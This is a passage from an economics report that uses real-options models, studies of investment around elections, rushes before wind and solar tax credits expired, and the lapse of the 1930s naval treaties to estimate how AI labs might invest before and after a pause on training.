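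Weeds's formulas show how much the result depends on volatility. Suppose each project costs 100 and has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so that a lone firm would succeed after two years on average, and the interest rate is 4%. The patent must be worth 108 for a lone firm to break even. If the patent's value has a volatility of 20% a year, a lone firm waits until it is worth 216. With two rivals, the first starts at 109, just above break-even, and the second at 252. If volatility is 50%, a lone firm waits until 532, while two rivals can both wait until about 1,024 and then start on the same day.

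Weeds compares firms that hold back to distance runners who stay in a pack because if one sprints, the rest will too. When the firms do invest, the burst is larger than two cooperating labs would choose, because cooperating labs would start one project first and keep the other in reserve.

Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, argues that firms are more likely to hold back from investing when the first firm's lead is temporary and rivals can react fast, and less likely when the lead lasts, for instance because customers find it costly to switch. In a survey, Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre (2004), in *Real Options and Strategic Competition*, report that firms with no existing business to protect always race. Two established AI companies might therefore both delay an expensive training run that would make their current models obsolete, but a well-funded newcomer without a product would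 have no reason to wait.

The same survey sets out Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property development, which is the most useful one for the end of a pause. Two developers each own an old building that they could replace with a better one, and a new building lowers the rent on the other's old one. If demand starts low and grows, one developer builds first and the other builds when demand reaches a higher level. If demand starts above that second level, both developers wait, then build together when demand either rises to a third, still higher level or falls back to the second. In a falling market, each fears that the other is about to build first. Grenadier used this to explain *development cascades*, in which construction of many buildings starts within a short time, and construction booms that begin after demand has dropped.

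During a pause, the value of a project can rise past the level at which the second firm would start, while no firm may start. In Weeds's example with 20% volatility, suppose the patent is worth 100 when the pause begins. Without a pause, one firm would start at 109 and the other at 252, perhaps years apart. If the patent is worth 450 when the pause ends, both start on the first day, because the value is above 416, the level at which they would choose to start together. If it is worth 300, both may wait, and then either good or bad news can prompt both to start. A pause could therefore end quietly and still lead to a surge months later, after disappointing news.

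Holding back also requires each company to see when the other has started. AI systems are released months after the work that produced them, so in the race model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals observe a lab's internal capabilities only after a delay. A lab that can train in secret can take a lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain. The danger of the technology may not deter companies from racing either. In the preemption game of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), raising the damage that everyone would suffer from a misaligned system does not slow a race already under way. A player that waits still faces that damage if its rival deploys such a system, and loses its influence if the rival's system works.

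Data on buildings support the idea that rivals reduce the value of waiting. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of returns cut the probability that developers would build by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices. When a project had more potential competitors nearby, risk specific to that project no longer delayed it. Being second matters less for buildings than for AI models, though, since the second building on a street still finds tenants.

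Rivalry also affects what companies do during a pause, because the penalty for being late depends on how many rivals have prepared. Under the earlier rule, a company prepares if p, the chance of an early end, times this penalty is larger than (1 − p) times its loss if the pause continues. Suppose the penalty is 40 if most rivals have prepared and 10 if none have, and the loss on a specialized cluster is 60. At p = 0.7, a company whose rivals have prepared compares 28 with 18 and builds. If its rivals are idle, it compares 7 with 18 and waits. The same is true for any p between about 0.60 and 0.86, so within that range either all companies prepare or none do. A rumour that one lab is building could move the whole industry from waiting to preparing.

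### A few labs and fewer suppliers

Maoz and Ruble's model has many small firms, which can buy any amount of capacity at a fixed cost and use it immediately. In practice, a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, so a run cannot take the form of an instant jump in capacity.

Suppose the suppliers can deliver five clusters a quarter and the labs together want 50 before a pause begins. The suppliers can raise the price until some labs drop out, or hold it and let a ten-quarter queue form. If they raise it, they take much of the profit that drew the labs in, and spending surges but deliveries do not. If they let a queue form, labs that foresee it will order earlier to get a good place. Weeds makes a related point about research, where a shortage of skilled workers would increase the advantage of starting early. Scarcity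 therefore limits how much capacity a run can add, but it also makes labs order sooner.

The same thing can happen before the end of a pause. If everyone expects chip prices to jump when training resumes, chips will look like a bargain in the last months of the pause, and buyers will bid the price up well before it ends. This is more like a run on a central bank's currency reserves, where people rush to buy before a limited stock runs out, than like Maoz and Ruble's mechanism, which works even when capacity is unlimited. Chip orders could then peak before the pause ends, and training runs could peak only afterwards.

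The small number of buyers also matters. A lab that orders a large share of all chips raises the price it pays, so it would rather spread out its purchases. It also takes into account that each model it adds reduces the profit from entering before a pause, whereas a small firm can ignore its own effect on the market. Maoz and Ruble mention research on a monopolist, which also invests faster before a subsidy ends and more slowly afterwards, but adds capacity in increments. An AI industry of five or six labs probably falls between that steady acceleration and a competitive run, with the threat of preemption pushing it towards a run.

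Supplier limits have little effect on chips that companies already own. If five clusters a quarter keep arriving during a three-year training cap, 60 will be in place when it ends, and companies could use all of them for training that day. Suppliers could add only 20 more in the following year. Rationing would spread out the spending after such a pause but would barely delay the first large training runs. After a construction moratorium, companies would still need buildings and power for the new clusters, and supplier limits would slow the whole recovery.

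## Firm data: waiting under uncertain policy

Real-options theory predicts that firms postpone irreversible investment while government policy is uncertain. Economists have tested this on company records from dozens of countries, mostly by tracking what firms spend before elections, and they usually find that investment drops by 2% to 15%. They agree much less about what happens next. Some find that firms make up most of the postponed spending within a few quarters, others find that recovery takes years, and a study of US states finds no recovery.

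### Spending before an election

Recessions make policy harder to predict and also cut investment directly, so a recession could explain why uncertainty rises and investment falls in the same year. Elections help researchers address this problem because they create uncertainty about future policy on dates that firms do not choose and that many countries fix by law. Countries also vote in different years, so researchers can compare firms that face an election with firms elsewhere that do not.

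The best-known study of this kind, by Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook, covers publicly traded firms in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* (Calabria 2011), a Cato Institute post, summarized it shortly before publication. Elections reduced investment by an average of 4.8%, after controlling for economic conditions and firms' investment opportunities. The drop was larger when the incumbent had a reputation for being market-friendly.

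In a follow-up, *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, Julio and Yook (2013) tracked the money that US companies put into their foreign affiliates each quarter from 1994 to mid-2010, in a sample that included 184 national elections. The flow into a country fell by about 12% in the quarter leading up to its election. In countries where the law fixes the date, so that no government could time the vote to suit the economy, the drop was 9.5%. The drop was almost three times as large in close elections, won by less than about seven percentage points, as in other elections.

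Something other than uncertainty might still cause the drop. For example, governments often try to stimulate the economy before a vote, and the extra public spending could crowd out private investment. Julio and Yook therefore compared direct investment with purchases of foreign shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly. In the same countries and quarters, only direct investment fell significantly, as real-options theory predicts. The comparison is a little weaker because purchases of shares and bonds vary so much from quarter to quarter that a 12% drop would be hard to detect. Still, the difference between direct investment and share purchases was statistically significant.

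Elections for US state governors give researchers many more votes to study within one economy. In *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, Jens found that investment fell by 5% before all such elections, and by up to 15% among firms that were especially exposed to politics. She also found that close races tend to coincide with downturns, which distorts a simple comparison of close and lopsided elections. She corrected for this using term limits, which create open contests whatever the state of the economy. The corrected effect of a close race was more than twice as large as the simple comparison suggested.

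### Uncertainty without a date

Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion studied uncertainty with no scheduled end. They used an index that three other economists built from newspaper coverage of economic policy, the number of tax provisions about to expire, and disagreement among forecasters. They estimated that doubling the index lowers firms' quarterly investment rates by an average of 8.7%, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The index nearly tripled during the 2008–09 financial crisis, which they thought might account for almost a third of the 32% fall in capital investment over the period.

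Their study is more vulnerable to the recession problem than the election studies are, because a financial crisis both increases newspaper coverage of policy and reduces demand. To address this, they controlled for general economic uncertainty, and the link between policy uncertainty and investment remained. They also found a much stronger effect in firms whose investments were harder to reverse and in firms that depended more on government spending. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, adds that the link does not come only from elections, since the index also moves with events such as disputes over the US debt ceiling.

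Neither step fully solves the problem. A recession may also hurt firms with specialized factories more than others, because they cannot sell their equipment when orders fall. The 8.7% estimate is therefore less reliable than the 5% estimate before governor elections, and the claim about the financial crisis is less reliable still.

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied how oil drilling in Texas responded to uncertainty about prices rather than policy. A company cannot recover the cost of drilling a well but can usually delay drilling, so the decision is close to the textbook case of investment under uncertainty. Kellogg inferred expected volatility from the prices of options on oil futures, which rise when traders expect larger price swings. He found that drilling responded to changes in expected volatility about as strongly as was optimal in his model, and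 that companies would have lost significant sums by ignoring those changes. Traders' expectations also explained drilling better than past price swings did.

This gives some support to Pindyck's claim that investment thresholds rise with volatility. But an oil company in Texas has little effect on the price of oil, and a rival's well rarely makes the company's own well worthless. Competing AI companies have much more to lose by waiting.

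### Postponed, moved or lost

A firm that holds back a project while policy is uncertain may carry it out later, carry it out somewhere else, or drop it. Only the first can produce a surge, and only if spending rises above its usual level. If a firm that usually spends 100 a quarter spends 90 for a year and then returns to 100, it never makes up the missing 40. To do so, it must spend more than 100 for a time, as firms do in the boom Stokey predicts.

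Julio and Yook conclude that US companies' foreign investment returns to normal after a US election. Their estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much of the earlier shortfall the companies then made up. For each row of the table, the calculation compares the total estimated shortfall in the two quarters leading up to the vote with the estimated excess in the following quarter.

| Election | Foreign investment measured against | Share of the shortfall recovered in the next quarter |
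|---|---|---|
| In the country receiving the investment | US companies' existing holdings there | 54% |
| In the country receiving the investment, fixed dates only | US companies' existing holdings there | 29% |
| In the United States | US companies' existing holdings abroad | 116% |
| In the United States | The receiving country's GDP | 47% |

The 54% estimate is too imprecise to rule out no recovery. The 116% estimate, which would mean a complete rebound, rests on only four US presidential elections. Because these are held in early November, the quarter of recovery runs from October to December, and an ordinary year-end rise in investment could account for part of the rebound. The fixed-date elections are the cleanest test. In those, companies recovered less than a third of the shortfall within one quarter, though they may have recovered more later.

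Investment also typically recovers most, but not all, of its decline in the quarters after a governor election, according to Jens's findings reported in Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* (2016). The rebound depends on whether the incumbent wins, not just on the election being over. Jens also points out that a six-month delay is costly even if the project eventually goes ahead, because welders and electricians go without that work in the meantime.

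The effect of uncertainty on investment seems to fade more slowly when the uncertainty has no set end date. In Gulen and Ion's results, the damage to investment grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight. Once the uncertainty ends, firms do invest more to meet pent-up demand, but the rebound takes two to three years.

The size of the rebound depends heavily on its speed. Suppose companies normally spend 100 a quarter, and doubled uncertainty cuts this by 8.7% for a year, so they postpone about 35 of spending. If they make it all up over the next ten quarters, they spend 3.5% more than normal, which would be hard to notice in an industry that is already growing. If they make it up in one quarter, spending jumps by 35%. Gulen and Ion's estimate of two to three years is much closer to the slower case.

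The difference may arise partly because firms all learn an election result on the same night, while confidence in economic policy returns gradually and at different times for different firms. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their samples and methods. If it is right, the end of an AI pause would resemble an election more than the end of a financial crisis, at least if governments announced the new rules on the same day.

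Governments might well announce the end of a pause before deciding what would follow. Companies often face similar uncertainty after an election. In the Netherlands, parties took 225 days to form a government after the 2017 election. In *Political elections and corporate investment*, Amore and Corina (2021) studied listed firms in 39 countries and found that they cut investment around elections less in countries with plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, than in other countries. They argue that these elections usually settle who will govern, and therefore what policy will be, much sooner than elections that lead to coalition talks.

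Cross-border capital flows show a similar lag. *Elections uncertainty and the ebb and flow of global capital*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, reports that private capital inflows fall around elections and stay low afterwards. In the least politically stable 25% of countries, they fall by 28% in the quarter of the election. An AI company told it could resume training under approval rules still being negotiated would have a similar reason to keep waiting.

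Nathan Falk and Cameron Shelton found the clearest case of investment that does not come back. They studied manufacturing in US states and, like Jens, relied on races in which the governor could not run again. Because a close race creates little doubt about policy if the candidates agree, they also measured how far apart the two parties were in each state, using the voting records of its members of Congress. According to the American Economic Association's *Politically risky business* (2019), doubling policy uncertainty around an election reduced manufacturing investment by roughly 2.5% in a typical state, and investment did not significantly recover afterwards. Investment rose in neighboring states during election years, so much of the missing investment had probably moved there.

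Louisiana's film industry is an example. The state drew large productions in the 2000s with tax credits, but the credits became an issue in the 2015 race for governor, and Disney/ABC executives chose to film elsewhere. National elections may cause only temporary slowdowns, according to the article, because moving a project to another country costs far more than moving it to another state.

Some AI projects could move abroad, though. A company that expected the United States to restrict data centers might sign a contract for a site in another country, and it would not move the project back when the restriction ended. The rebound in the United States would then be smaller, although the world's total compute might be no lower. An international pause would prevent most of these moves, so more of the postponed projects would still be waiting when the pause ended.

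### Ordinary caution at an AI company

Since the firms whose spending was hardest to reverse held back most, uncertainty should delay data-center buildings and grid connections more than chips. Competition reduces the incentive to wait. In *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (2018), Alice Bonaime, Gulen and Ion found that policy uncertainty discourages company takeovers, but has less effect on deals that competition makes impossible to delay. A lab that fears losing a site or a place in the queue for chips is in a similar position to a company bidding against a rival.

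Research spending may even rise with uncertainty. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Research finds political uncertainty leads to growth, innovation* describes work by Julian Atanassov on research spending around governor elections. In his example, a firm could spend $9 million on early solar panel research. In a stable political environment the research is worth only $7.26 million, so the firm would not do it. But the research also gives the firm an option to build a business later, and that option is worth more when the possible outcomes differ more. When one candidate for governor supports green technology and the other opposes it, the firm can expand if the first wins and stop if the second does.

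Small experiments during a training cap could work in the same way, because a lab would pay a little for the chance to use a better method later. But the evidence on such spending is mixed. *Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty* reports that firms' investment in intangible assets, a broad class that includes patents and software, fell by 4.47% in parliamentary election years.

Like the firm in Stokey's model, the firms in these studies were legally free to invest. The estimates therefore give a rough idea of how cautious companies might be about investing in buildings and chips under a training cap, but election studies can't show how companies would behave when a ban on the largest training runs ended. China's suspensions of stock-market listings are a closer comparison to such a ban, because they blocked companies that were ready to list.

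Companies would choose to delay much less work than the law would force them to delay. Suppose a three-year training cap doubled policy uncertainty and companies cut data-center construction by 8.7% for all three years, although Gulen and Ion traced that effect for only two. By the end, they would have postponed about one quarter's worth of normal construction. If they cut it by 15%, as Jens found among the most exposed firms, they would have postponed a little under two quarters' worth. The cap would have made them postpone or abandon three years' worth of training runs above it.

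## Natural experiments: rushes before credits and subsidies expire

When a tax credit expires on a set date, every firm in the industry has the same deadline to build with the credit, and monthly statistics show how many build before it. The expiration resembles the start of an AI pause, before which companies would have a last chance to train without limits. It gives little direct evidence about the months after a pause ends, because no government had stopped these firms from building.

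### The wind credit's booms and slumps

The United States has subsidized wind power since 1992 through the Production Tax Credit, which cuts a wind farm's tax bill for each kilowatt-hour it generates in its first ten years. The credit was 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2011. Congress kept granting it for short periods. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), Congress let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004 and renewed it retroactively months later each time. Developers rushed to finish before each deadline, and installations slumped the following year.

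The table's figures for 2000 to 2004 come from *Blowing It*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M. Those for 2012 and 2013 come from the wind industry's trade association, as quoted in TriplePundit's *U.S. Wind Energy Could Double, But It’s Deja-vu All Over Again* (2014).

| Year | The credit | New wind capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | In force, after a renewal in December 1999 | 43 |
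| 2001 | Due to expire on 31 December | about 1,700 |
| 2002 | Lapsed until a renewal in March | 410 |
| 2003 | Due to expire on 31 December | about 1,700 |
| 2004 | Lapsed until a renewal in October | 480 |
| 2012 | Due to expire on 31 December | 13,131 |
| 2013 | In force, after a renewal in the first days of January | 1,087 |

The largest rush came in 2012. To qualify for the credit, a wind farm had to be operating by 31 December. EIA's *Wind industry installs almost 5,300 MW of capacity in December* (2013) counted 59 new projects that month, totaling 5,253 megawatts. That was about 40% of the year's total and the largest monthly increase in the history of US wind power. Congress renewed the credit almost as soon as it expired, yet installations fell by 92% in 2013. The industry installed no large turbines in the second quarter, according to RMI, an energy research group.

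The loss of the credit cannot explain the slumps of 2000 and 2013, since developers could claim it in both years. One cause was that developers had finished every project they could before the deadline, leaving few in development. Suppliers had also slowed down in the months before it because they expected no orders afterwards. A wind farm takes three to four years to plan and build, so the industry could not restart at once.

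Stalled negotiations were another cause. Most wind farms need a long-term contract with an electricity utility before banks will lend to them. Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* gives an example in which wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. If the credit is certain to be renewed, the developer and the utility agree on 3 cents. If it is certain not to be renewed, they agree on 5 cents, provided the utility values the power that highly. If renewal is uncertain, the developer can't accept less than 5 cents, because its lenders assume the credit won't be renewed. The utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would get a windfall if the credit were renewed. They don't sign a contract until Congress decides, even if the utility wants the power.

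A contract with one price if the credit was renewed and another if it expired would solve this, but Barradale found that utilities avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want Congress to see what they would pay without the credit. In a 2006 survey, wind developers estimated that 42% of their projects would go ahead even if the credit ended permanently. That figure is rough, because the survey sampled wind conference attendees and had a response rate of 8–9%, but it fits the view that waiting caused much of each slump.

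AI companies could run into the same problem during a pause. A lab would pay more rent for a data center it could soon use for training than for one it could use only for inference. If the landlord's lenders assumed a long pause and the lab feared overpaying, the landlord and the lab might wait for the government to decide. Companies that own their data centers would avoid this negotiation, but they still wouldn't know when the pause would end.

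### Chen's study of the 2012 rush

Deadlines have concentrated wind investment, but the timing alone does not show how much of that investment would have happened anyway. *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen 2024) estimates this using data on US wind farms that opened between 2003 and 2019. The data include opening dates, turbine types, output, sales contracts and, for about 42% of the farms, scheduled construction start dates from aviation safety filings. Chen estimated the other start dates from typical construction times.

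In December 2012, about ten times as many wind farms opened as in an average month since 2001. Construction took about nine months throughout the period and only slightly less for projects begun in 2012, and grid operators did not speed up their approvals. The rush therefore came mainly from developers deciding to build sooner, and they drew on projects that had been waiting for years. Some projects that started construction in 2011 had joined the queue for a grid connection before 2006.

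Developers paid for hurrying by buying worse turbines. Chen compared farms started in 2008–2013 with those started in the following years:

| | 2008–2013 | From 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rotor diameter | 88.0 meters | 109.7 meters |
| Average height of the turbine hub | 80.1 meters | 85.3 meters |
| Output in the first year, as a share of the maximum possible | 32% | 41% |

Average turbine prices also fell, from a peak of about $1,700 per kilowatt in 2008–2009 to below $1,000 after 2015. A developer who waited would have got more electricity for less money.

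Chen built a model of this choice. Each year, a developer with a grid connection either builds or waits. Building now secures ten years of credits and gives the developer first pick of utilities that still need renewable power to meet state quotas. Waiting gives access to better turbines, but the credit might be gone. The value of waiting is therefore

b × (value if Congress renews the credit) + (1 − b) × (value if it does not)

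where b is the chance of renewal that developers perceive. Chen estimated the costs of entering the market from 2014 to 2018, when generous rules on finishing late had removed most of the pressure, and then calculated what value of b would explain how much developers built in earlier years. For those who started in 2011, b was about 0.3. For those who started in 2012, it was 0.84.

The 2011 estimate has a standard error of 0.23, so the data are compatible both with developers who were nearly certain of losing the credit and with developers who thought renewal more likely than not. A cash grant also distorts the estimate. Between 2009 and 2012, developers could take a grant worth 30% of their costs instead of the credit, but they had to start construction by the end of 2011. The EIA attributes much of the 2011 rebound to this grant. Chen treats the grant and the credit as one, so the estimated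 30% chance of renewal probably partly reflects developers hurrying to meet the grant deadline, which they knew was real.

With that caution, the model suggests that the deadline mostly changed when projects started. Had developers been sure of renewal, they would have started 53% fewer projects in 2011 and about 24% more per year from 2012 to 2018. The postponed projects would have started about three and a half years later. The total number of projects over 2008–2018 would have been almost the same, at 469 instead of 464. Total output would have been 8.7% higher because later projects would have used better turbines and found buyers with more unmet demand. Chen estimates the gain to society at $5.9 billion, assuming that each ton of carbon dioxide does $80 of damage.

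A further simulation separated the effect of uncertainty about renewal from the effect of pessimism about it. In this simulation, the government announced at the start of 2011 whether it would renew the credit, with the odds unchanged at 40%. Developers who learned that the credit would continue could wait for better turbines, and the others hurried. The early announcement produced only 14% of the gain from guaranteed renewal. Most of the loss came from developers expecting a smaller subsidy than they eventually received. By analogy, early notice alone would do little to prevent a rush to train before an AI pause, since a lab that knew the pause was coming would have more reason to hurry than a lab that only feared it.

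AI has a version of the turbine problem. A lab that trains its best model six months early uses older algorithms and the chips it already has, and the model may also be smaller, as in Nagy and Kort's analysis. If the pause then bars a replacement, customers have to use the rushed model until the pause ends.

### Deadlines for starting instead of finishing

When Congress renewed the wind credit in January 2013, it changed the rule so that a project qualified if its developer began construction by the end of the year. Spending 5% of the project's cost was enough to count as beginning construction, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases 2012 Wind Technologies Market Report*. The next rush was therefore in construction starts. The industry completed only about 1,100 megawatts in 2013 but ended the year with a record 12,000 megawatts under construction.

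The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 then promised credits for about a decade. *US wind energy monitor 2024 year in review* (2025), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that the rush of wind installations many expected after the act never came, and connects this with the absence of an immediate deadline. Wind installations in 2024 were the lowest since 2013. An analyst at the firm blamed a push to qualify for the old credit in 2022, so the slump after that push lasted two years past the deadline.

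Congress brought the deadlines back with a tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. According to the Solar Energy Industries Association's *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review*, projects had to either begin construction before 4 July 2026, which gave them four years to finish, or enter service by the end of 2027. The four-year window is a *safe harbor*, a rule that lets projects started before a deadline keep the old terms if they finish within a set time.

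Developers could qualify for the credits cheaply. *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* (Groom, 2026) lists site work, purchases of key equipment, logged worker hours and spending a share of the project's cost among the ways to qualify. The credits were worth at least 30% of a project's cost, so a small early payment gave developers the option to claim a large subsidy later. By the deadline, developers had secured credits for 216 to 240 gigawatts of solar capacity, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026). That is roughly the capacity of the whole existing US solar fleet.

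Finished capacity has changed far less. PV Tech's *US adds 43.2GW of new solar PV capacity in 2025* reports that installations weakened in the fourth quarter of 2025 because developers concentrated on qualifying new projects and felt less urgency about finishing old ones. In the second quarter of 2026, the industry installed 11.4 gigawatts, 45% more than a year earlier, and large solar farms supplied almost all of the increase. SEIA nevertheless expects annual installations to stay at about 44 gigawatts through 2031, because permits and grid connections limit how fast developers can build. Four years at that rate would add only 176 gigawatts, so some of the qualifying projects will probably not be finished in time.

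The 2012 rule required wind farms to be finished by the deadline, and completions collapsed the following year. The new rule requires only that projects have started, so developers rushed through paperwork, orders and early site work and will spread construction over several years. Marshall (2026), in *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out*, likewise reported that many large solar developers had planned ahead and that the deadline might cause little disruption.

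Wind developers also rushed, ordering 2.8 gigawatts of turbines between April and June 2026 (DiGangi, *Wind turbine orders hit 2.8 GW in Q2*, 2026). This was the highest level in three years, according to Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026). Some of these orders reflect demand for electricity from AI data centers, so the deadline does not explain all of them.

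Developers who rushed to qualify for the credits could also gain from higher power prices. An analysis by LevelTen Energy, which connects buyers and sellers of renewable electricity, found that the end of the credits could raise contract prices for wind and solar power by 40% to 50%. Developers who qualified in time will compete against newcomers with much higher costs. In Maoz and Ruble's model, this protection from later entrants draws firms into a run, although developers here also had the more obvious motive of collecting the credit.

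### Solar panels in China and electric cars in the United States

In China, a deadline for finishing projects produced a sharper spike. In February 2025, the government announced that solar and wind projects connected to the grid from 1 June would sell their electricity at market prices instead of guaranteed ones. According to China's National Energy Administration, developers connected about 45 gigawatts of solar capacity in April and about 93 in May, almost five times as much as in May 2024, then about 14 in June and 11 in July. Developers had less than four months' notice, so most of the May projects must have been well advanced before the announcement.

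American car buyers had even less time. The July 2025 tax law ended the federal credit for electric cars, worth up to $7,500, on 30 September. The research firm Cox Automotive estimated that Americans bought about 438,000 new electric cars in the third quarter, a record, and about 234,000 in the fourth. The electric share of new-car sales fell from 10.5% to 5.8%. Combined sales for the two quarters were slightly lower than in the second half of 2024, so the rush brought purchases forward without increasing the total.

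Homeowners reacted more weakly when the tax credit for home solar systems that households buy themselves expired at the end of 2025. PV Tech reports that the expected rush of home installations did not appear that year, though SEIA thinks early demand helped keep the first quarter of 2026 strong. By the second quarter, home installations were 12% below the previous year's level, and SEIA expects them to fall 23% for 2026 as a whole. Households may find it harder than developers to hurry, since they depend on local installers and do not keep a stock of projects ready to build.

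### Why long-lived assets respond most

All these subsidies applied to particular products, whereas temporary depreciation allowances cover many kinds of equipment, which lets economists compare how strongly different assets respond. A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years. In 2002, Congress let firms deduct 30% of the cost of most new equipment immediately, and in 2003 it raised this to 50%. The allowance expired at the end of 2004.

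Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro studied bonus depreciation in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (2008). This policy let firms deduct part of an investment's cost immediately. Equipment with long tax lives benefited most, because its owners would otherwise have waited longest for their deductions. Suppose a firm pays tax at 35%, discounts the future at 7% a year and normally deducts a machine's cost in equal yearly amounts, starting at once. Deducting half the cost immediately is worth 2.1% of the price if the machine's tax life is five years and 7.6% if it is 20 years.

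Purchases of long-lived assets would respond more to an expiring subsidy even if all assets received the same subsidy. A firm that buys a machine before it needs it loses interest on the money and some of the machine's useful life. If a subsidy saves a share s of the price, the interest rate is r and the asset loses a share d of its value each year, the firm gains by buying up to about s/(r + d) years early, even if the machine stands idle until it is needed. With a 10% subsidy and 4% interest, an asset that loses 4% of its value a year is worth buying up to 15 months early, while one that loses a third of its value a year is worth buying only about three months early.

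House and Shapiro consider the limiting case of a very long-lived asset. Its value depends almost entirely on the distant future, which a temporary tax break does not change, so a firm hardly cares whether it buys the asset this year or next and will move the purchase for a small saving. They found that investment rose sharply in the equipment that benefited most. A subsidy worth 1% of the price raised investment by an estimated 6% to 14%. The effect on the whole economy was modest, roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of output and 100,000 to 200,000 jobs.

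Eric Zwick and James Mahon, in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), examined the tax records of more than 120,000 firms. The bonus depreciation allowance raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other investment, by 10.4% in 2001–2004, and a later version raised it by 16.9% in 2008–2010. Small firms responded 95% more strongly than large ones. Firms responded strongly when the deduction gave them cash immediately, but not when the benefit came only in later years.

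House and Shapiro's theory implies that firms mostly moved purchases forward. Zwick and Mahon's results suggest that part of the increase was new investment, since a small firm short of cash may have been unable to buy a machine without the tax saving. The largest AI companies can raise money easily, so a deadline would probably change the timing of their spending more than the total.

AI chips age quickly, while data-center buildings and grid connections last for decades, so a deadline that applied equally to all three would lead companies to move up investment in buildings and grid connections the most. A trained model normally has a short life because competitors replace it within months. A pause would extend that life by keeping those competitors out, so a lab would gain by training the model further in advance.

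### From an expiring credit to the start of a pause

The wind and solar rushes depended on a stock of projects that developers could bring forward. The equivalent for AI labs is the compute they already have, because chips ordered a few months before a pause would arrive too late. Suppose a lab uses 30% of its chips for its largest training run, 30% for experiments and 40% for inference. It could double the compute for a last run by suspending its experiments, and increase it further by serving fewer customers. A rush to train would therefore mainly change how labs use their chips, and might barely raise spending on new ones.

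Whether a pause exempted training runs already under way would affect both the size and the kind of rush. If it stopped those runs too, labs would hurry to finish them, as wind developers did with their projects in 2012. If it exempted them, labs would have a reason to start as many runs as possible with a little compute each, much as solar developers bought equipment to qualify for the credit.

Among these cases, the renewal of the wind credit after a lapse most resembles the end of a pause. Congress renewed the credit in March 2002, but developers installed only 410 megawatts that year and about 1,700 in 2003. Barradale assumes that the industry needed about 12 months after a renewal to bring new capacity online, though the interval may have shrunk with experience. A new deadline also contributed to the 2003 boom, so renewal alone might have produced a gentler recovery.

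Even this comparison fits a pause on AI training poorly, because wind developers had used up their ready projects in the rush before a lapse, whereas labs would come out of a training cap with a stockpile of chips. A moratorium on data center construction would be more like a lapse in the wind credit, since developers would need to sign contracts, hire builders and order equipment again before new data centers could open.

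## Historical cases: what happened when moratoria were lifted

Governments have occasionally stopped an activity outright and later let it restart. These cases are closer to an AI pause than subsidy deadlines are, because wind developers and car buyers who hurried to beat those deadlines were always free to build or buy. When a halt in battleship building expired, Britain started two ships on the first legal day, and after a halt in nuclear testing, the Soviet Union set off the largest human-made explosion in history. Oil companies, however, took months to resume drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after the US government ended a ban in 2010, and Chinese firms affected by a suspension of stock-market listings were still filing fewer patents years later.

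### Battleships after the naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, so every navy knew two years ahead when the limits would end.

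The treaties did not restrict planning. In January 1936 Britain approved a schedule for starting ten battleships by 1940–41, in yearly batches of two, three, two, two and one, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The newspaper report *Naval Building* (1936) states that in July Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that builders would start the first two as soon as the treaty permitted. Royal Museums Greenwich's *King George V (1939), Prince of Wales (1939), Duke of York* describes a hull plan for the new class with a shipbuilder's stamps from early November 1936 and alterations from 19 December.

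Britain laid the keels of the battleships King George V and Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937. The Auckland Star's *New Battleships* (1937) reported the next day that this was the earliest possible moment after the treaties expired. Three more keels followed on 5 May, 1 June and 20 July, according to Navypedia. Britain had not started a battleship since 1922, and it now started five, two annual batches, in less than seven months.

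The five ships were started within seven months but entered service over 20 months, from King George V in December 1940 to Howe in August 1942. Naval Gazing's *The King George V class* attributes the long gap to the outbreak of war. A training run takes months rather than the four or five years these ships took, so AI companies that started together would finish much closer together.

Starting first also put Britain at a disadvantage. A new treaty, signed in London in March 1936, still limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, and Britain designed the King George V class to fit those limits. Japan refused to accept the gun limit, which let the signatories move to larger guns. The United States had switched its design from 14-inch to 16-inch guns by the time it started its first new battleship, North Carolina, in October 1937. According to Naval Gazing, the British ships carried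 the smallest guns of any battleship built after the treaty. The ten months that the United States waited had value, as Pindyck's widget factory example would suggest. An AI company that started training on the first day after a pause might likewise have designed its run for rules that were about to change.

The expiry date explains why Britain laid down two battleships on the same morning, but not why it wanted ten. Germany and Japan were rearming, and Britain would probably have built many of these ships whenever the law allowed. Although every country knew the date in advance, only Britain acted on it at once. Japan, which had chosen to end the limits, did not start its first new battleship, Yamato, until November 1937.

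### Nuclear tests after the 1958–61 moratorium

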